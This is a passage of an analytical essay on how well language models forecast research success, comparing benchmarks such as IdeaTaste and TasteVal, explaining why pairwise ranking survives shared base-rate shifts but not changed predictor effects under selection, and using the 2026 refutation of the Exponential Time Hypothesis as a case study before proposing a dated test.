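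Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It scored 77%, while GPT-5 without this training scored 61%. The training and test sets had the same spread of publication years, so the 77% is weak evidence of how well the model would predict later work. On 705 pairs from fields outside NLP, with results published from 2024 on, the same model scored 46% and its best variant scored 49%. They counted an answer as right only if the model chose the same idea when they swapped the order, so guessing would score 25%.

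In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published through the end of 2025, then measured how closely the proposals resembled papers from 2026. Their benchmark was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that benchmark in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Only two of the six models finished training before 2026. The other four may have seen the 2026 papers, but they did no better on ideas.

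Resemblance shows whether a model anticipates what researchers will work on, not what will succeed. Zhong and colleagues also had eleven reviewers rate each document's expected success without knowing who or what had written it. The proposals averaged 50 out of 100 and the human papers 71. These ratings are opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests judgment inside a project. A model designs experiments for one of eight machine-learning tasks, and a separate coding agent runs them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. The benchmark does not test the choice of which problem to work on.

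In a side study, Jaffe and Sherburn did ask models for absolute predictions, in this case the scores of 1,173 experiments. They measured each error relative to the usual change between experiments. Repeating the last score (the "no change" rule) gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable, and the best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures. But the models saw the earlier scores from the same run, so they did not have to know the general level in advance, and a shift in that level between projects would hardly have shown in their errors.

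Two smaller benchmarks also rank research. The AI company Anthropic built one from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and scored models against researchers' preferences. Models did worse than researchers, but the researchers could revise their judgments after talking to each other and the models could not, as a reply in the online discussion of *TASTE* confirms. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations.

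| Study | What the model predicts | Chance of success? | Tested on later work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two ideas does better | No | Yes, for at least one idea in each pair |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two ideas does better | No | Not in the main test |
| Zhong and colleagues | What researchers will work on | No | Yes, for two of six models |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiments to run, and their scores | No, a score | New tasks, but no later period |

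### Payoff shifts that cancel and payoff shifts that don't

In the log-odds model, subtracting one project's log-odds from another's removes the base term:

difference in log-odds = predictor effect × (feature of A − feature of B)

So a change in the base term that affects every project equally leaves comparisons between projects unchanged. In the earlier example, projects with a good pilot study had a 40% chance of success and those with a bad pilot 8%. If we take one project of each kind and exactly one succeeds, it is the one with the good pilot 88% of the time. This figure stays the same when the base falls from 20% to 10%, even though the chances of success drop to 23% and 4%. It falls to 50% if the pilot stops predicting anything, and to 12% if the pilot's effect reverses.

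Pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't change when the payoffs of all ideas fall by the same amount, however large. A system like Wen and colleagues' could still be 77% accurate in a field where hardly any ideas work any more.

The fall matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend. Suppose each project costs £1 million and a success is worth £3 million, so a project is worth funding if its chance of success is above a third. The model gives favoured projects a 40% chance, which implies an average profit of about £0.2 million each. After the fall, they lose an average of about £0.3 million each, so no project is worth funding, even though the ranking is as good as before.

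Decisions about when to stop go wrong too. Suppose a team needs one success and keeps funding favoured projects until it gets one. If each project has a 40% chance of success, five attempts give the team a 93% chance of at least one. If the chance per project falls to 23%, five attempts give it a 73% chance, and it would need ten to be as sure as before. A team that budgeted for five would then run out of money without a success more than a quarter of the time.

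If the base rate of success falls in only one research direction, the resulting error does not cancel when projects are compared across directions. Suppose the base rate drops from 20% to 10% in direction X and stays at 20% in direction Y. The model rates a project in X at 45% and one in Y at 40%, and recommends X. The true chances are now 27% and 40%. Comparisons within each direction are still sound, but every comparison between them is off by 0.81 in log-odds, always in favour of X. Money and people therefore keep going to X after its success rate has fallen.

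This is a location shift in Clements and Hendry's sense, because the mean payoff of one group has changed but the effect of the pilot has not. Ranking is therefore immune only to location shifts that all the candidates share.

Most existing tests could not detect this kind of shift either. Wen and colleagues paired ideas from the same paper, and Mule and colleagues paired ideas from the same leaderboard, so both ideas usually belong to the same direction. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problem in advance. Only Zhong and colleagues let models choose between directions. In one area, they assigned topics and let the models read each other's proposals. The proposals then covered nearly all the tasks and methods that researchers later used, but only about half of their combinations. This shows how broad the proposals were, but not whether a model would detect that a direction had stopped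 producing useful results.

### Choosing projects brings the slope back

Clements and Hendry worry less about slope changes than about location shifts because the errors from a slope change average out over all observations. An economist has to forecast unemployment every quarter, whether it is high or low, but a funder funds only the proposals with high feature values, so it never sees the opposite errors that would cancel out the ones it does see. This argument is an inference from the algebra, not a published finding.

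For the chosen projects, the average change in log-odds that the old model misses is

change in base term + change in predictor effect × average feature of the chosen projects

Over all projects, the average feature is zero, so the product is also zero. But if the feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the funder picks the top tenth, the chosen projects average 1.75. Halving a predictor effect of 1 then lowers their log-odds by 0.88 on average, slightly more than the 0.81 drop from halving the base chance from 20% to 10%.

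Stricter selection makes this worse. If an AI system generates 100 ideas and the model picks the best one, the chosen idea's feature averages about 2.5, so halving the feature's effect lowers the idea's average outcome by 1.25. Wen et al. and Mule et al. both suggest using their models in roughly this way, to filter machine-generated ideas or to reward the system that generates them.

The example with two kinds of project shows what a funder would get. The old model forecasts 40% for the favoured projects in every row.

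| Change | Success rate if funder picks good pilots | Picks at random | Picks bad pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Base falls to 10% | 23% | 14% | 4% |
| Pilot stops predicting | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pilot's effect reverses | 8% | 24% | 40% |

The results are almost equally disappointing when the base falls (23%) and when the pilot stops predicting (20%). But choosing by pilot still beats choosing at random after the base falls, whereas the model adds nothing once the pilot stops predicting. After a reversal, the funder would do three times as well by choosing at random.

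The sizes of these changes are arbitrary. If the base fell to 2%, favoured projects would succeed only about 5% of the time, a worse outcome than under a reversal. The algebra shows that selection removes the slope's special protection, but not which term moves more in practice.

Selection also keeps some other errors in the taxonomy from averaging out. Errors in estimating the predictor effects roughly cancel over all projects, but the highest forecasts tend to be too high, even if nothing in the world has changed. This overestimation need not count as forecast failure, because a past record of chosen projects would show it too.

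A defender of Clements and Hendry could fairly describe all of this as still being about means. If the pilot is measured from the average of the *chosen* projects, a weaker pilot effect shows up as a lower mean success rate, much as the choice between counting owners and non-owners decided whether an intercept had moved. But that description can lead to the wrong correction. After the reversal, a funder who sees favoured projects succeed 8% of the time might lower all the model's log-odds by 2. The forecasts for favoured projects would then be exactly right, but the forecasts for the others would fall to about 1% when their true chance is 40%. The funder might then give up on a field that still had plenty of good projects.

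### How stable the predictors are

A base shared by both items cancels out in a pairwise comparison, so a drop in pairwise accuracy has to come from something else, such as changed predictor effects, poorer descriptions or more closely matched pairs. Mule and colleagues found the largest drop on record, from 77% to 46%, when they moved outside NLP.

Part of the drop came from harder questions. This test included the closest contests, which the main test had left out, and the untrained GPT-5 also fell, from 61% to 46%. But the trained model's 16-point lead disappeared. What it had learned from NLP leaderboards seems to have been of little use in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular properties. A variant trained to reason before answering kept a 3-point lead.

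This looks like a difference in predictor effects between fields. It is poor evidence about how quickly those effects change within one field, because the subject changed along with the date. The learning did transfer to Wen and colleagues' test pairs, where the best version of the small model got 67%, although none of the pairs overlapped with the training ideas.

Some of the learned effects look fragile. On the easiest pairs, most of Mule and colleagues' models tended to favour the newer idea. One model's output cited recency as the reason, although the descriptions had no dates. Newer methods usually win while a field is making progress. If progress on a benchmark stalled, a method's newness would no longer suggest that it was better.

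Wen and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They used a language model to suggest traits that might separate the ideas their system preferred from the rest, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system's accuracy was 81% when the winning idea had the trait and 69% when the losing idea had it. For one of the worst traits, a focus on a specific domain, accuracy was 81% and 62%. If the share of winners with that trait fell from 75% to 25% and accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall from 76% to 67%. The system would be noticeably worse but still useful, so it would probably take several effects changing together to ruin it.

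Outdated knowledge may matter more than any one trait. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5-turbo, whose knowledge ends in September 2021, and it reached only 54%. They suspect that outdated knowledge is part of the reason, but GPT-3.5-turbo is also a weaker model, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, a large body of theoretical work lost its main assumption within days. The assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its model, whose running time has an exponent that grows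 more slowly than n. Anthropic then released its own refutation.

Researchers had assumed ETH, or a stronger version that was refuted along with it, to show that other problems are hard. A typical theorem states that if ETH is true, then finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the conclusions of such theorems may still be true, but the theorems no longer give a reason to believe them.

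Suppose a model learned from papers up to September 2026 and has to judge a proposal to show that some problem is hard by assuming ETH. The old papers suggest that this approach is productive. The model's forecast is now much too high, and it will be too high for each such proposal until someone updates the model. This is very close to the run of one-sided errors that Clements and Hendry describe.

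If the model has a yes-or-no feature for assuming ETH, a lower payoff for that research direction is the same thing as a change in the feature's effect. The same was true of the customer's state in the model that predicts which customers will leave.

The effect on neighbouring work is more helpful. Payoffs in computational complexity fell for some work but not all of it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simplification. People looking for faster algorithms gained new openings, while people proving conditional hardness lost theirs. One constant for the whole field would be wrong about both groups, so a changed feature effect describes the change better at that level. If ETH-based hardness is treated as a separate direction, a lower payoff describes it equally well.

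A broader feature, such as "relies on an unproved hypothesis", would have misled the model in another way. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses four assumptions that he had believed. Besides ETH, two others turned out to be false because Anthropic found slightly faster algorithms for 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) and APSP (finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network). The fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so results that had assumed it now hold without any assumption. A model with only the broader feature would have been too optimistic about projects that relied on any of the first three assumptions and too pessimistic about those that relied on the fourth.

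Some old results are even used differently now. Researchers had shown that 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, and took this as evidence that all of them are hard. Gasarch notes that the same proofs now give faster algorithms for all of them. The improvement is tiny, from n² steps to n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that cuts the steps by less than 2%, even if the new method adds no overhead.

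Everything here also depends on what counts as success:

- If it means proving a correct theorem, ETH-based projects have become trivially easy, because anything follows from a false assumption.
- If it means telling programmers which problems they can't solve quickly, little has changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could hold.
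- If it means evidence of how hard a problem really is, which is what theorists mostly wanted, the payoff has dropped to almost nothing. It may partly recover if they settle on weaker assumptions. Gasarch suggests, for example, that 3SUM may need about n^1.5 steps, then jokes that an AI will find a way to do it in n^1.499999.

This episode can reasonably be read as support for the view that location shifts matter most. The mean payoff of a whole class of projects moved at once, while the things that made one ETH-based proposal better than another probably stayed much the same, so a model comparing two such proposals would still rank them sensibly. The episode can also be read as support for the view that predictor effects matter most, because the model would go wrong when comparing an ETH-based proposal with a search for faster algorithms, and no correction to the field's overall success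 rate would fix this. For ranking, whether the change affects all the candidates equally matters more than whether it is called a location shift or a change in predictor effects.

ETH is probably an easy case too, because the refutation was public and had a date, so a model with an up-to-date search tool could read about it. Wen and colleagues' system has such a tool, though they have not tested whether it can use this kind of news. When a feature slowly stops predicting success, there is no announcement for a model to find.

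### Learning only from funded projects

A funder who follows the model sees only the results of favoured projects. In the two-group example, the feature is then +1 in every observation, so the funder can estimate only the sum of the base term and the predictor effect. A success rate of 23% could mean that the base has fallen to 10% and the pilot is as informative as before, or that the base is still 20% and the pilot effect has dropped from 1 to 0.19, which makes the pilot nearly worthless. Funding another hundred favoured projects would not show which change had happened.

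A funder can tell these changes apart by funding some projects that the model rates low. If nothing has changed, replacing ten of every hundred favoured projects with unfavoured ones loses about three successes. But it reveals a reversal quickly, because ten unfavoured projects would produce three or more successes 84% of the time after a reversal and less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. Telling a fallen base rate from a nearly worthless pilot takes longer. Unfavoured projects would succeed 4% of the time if the base rate had fallen and 17% of the time if the pilot had become nearly worthless, so a funder would need about 30 of them to tell the difference reliably.

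Published research has the same gap. Wen and colleagues' training pairs come from conference papers, so they contain only ideas that somebody thought worth trying and reporting. The unpublished projects are the exception, but expert researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

Slow feedback adds to the problem, because a funder may wait years to learn whether a project succeeded, and the old forecasts stay in use until then. *TasteVal* tasks, by contrast, usually return a score within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

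### A test with dates

To separate the two kinds of error, researchers need forecasts fixed on one date and outcomes from a later one. A research group could freeze a model, along with its search tool, and have it give a probability of success for each of several hundred proposed projects in a few research directions. The group would define success in advance, for instance as beating the best published result on a named benchmark within a year. It would then carry out a random sample of the projects, including ones to which the model gave a very low probability.

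Once the results are in, the group adjusts the old forecasts in stages, using half of the projects to fit each adjustment and the other half to score it:

1. Add one constant to all the log-odds. Any improvement points to a payoff shift that every project shares.
2. Give each direction its own constant. Any further improvement points to shifts confined to particular directions.
3. Re-estimate the predictor effects. A language model has no explicit list of features, so the group would stretch or shrink the spread of forecasts within each direction, and add effects for traits it had listed beforehand, such as how new or how specialised an idea is.

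The stages overlap, as the terms of the taxonomy do, so the group should also run them in reverse order and see how much the answer changes. It should measure each trait relative to its average before the freeze, and apply the same adjustments to projects from just before the freeze that the model never trained on. Errors that also appear there come from ordinary overfitting or bad calibration, not from change. The group should analyze the top tenth of projects separately because, by the selection argument, changed effects should do the most harm there.

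In the two-group example, 200 randomly chosen projects would reveal the fall in the base rate almost every time, and a halving of the pilot's effect about four times in five. Several directions would need more projects. At 103 hours each, even 200 projects would take about 20,000 hours of expert work. AI agents could make this far cheaper for some kinds of research. A *TasteVal* run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing time.

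No published study appears to have run this test. Zhong and colleagues come closest in how they handle dates, because they can move their cut-off forward every year, but they would have to measure actual results instead of resemblance to later papers. If Clements and Hendry's conclusion carries over to research, the constants in stages 1 and 2 should remove most of the new error, even among the favoured projects. If most of the error remains until stage 3, the model no longer captures what makes a project succeed, and updating it with the new success rates will not help anyone choose between projects.
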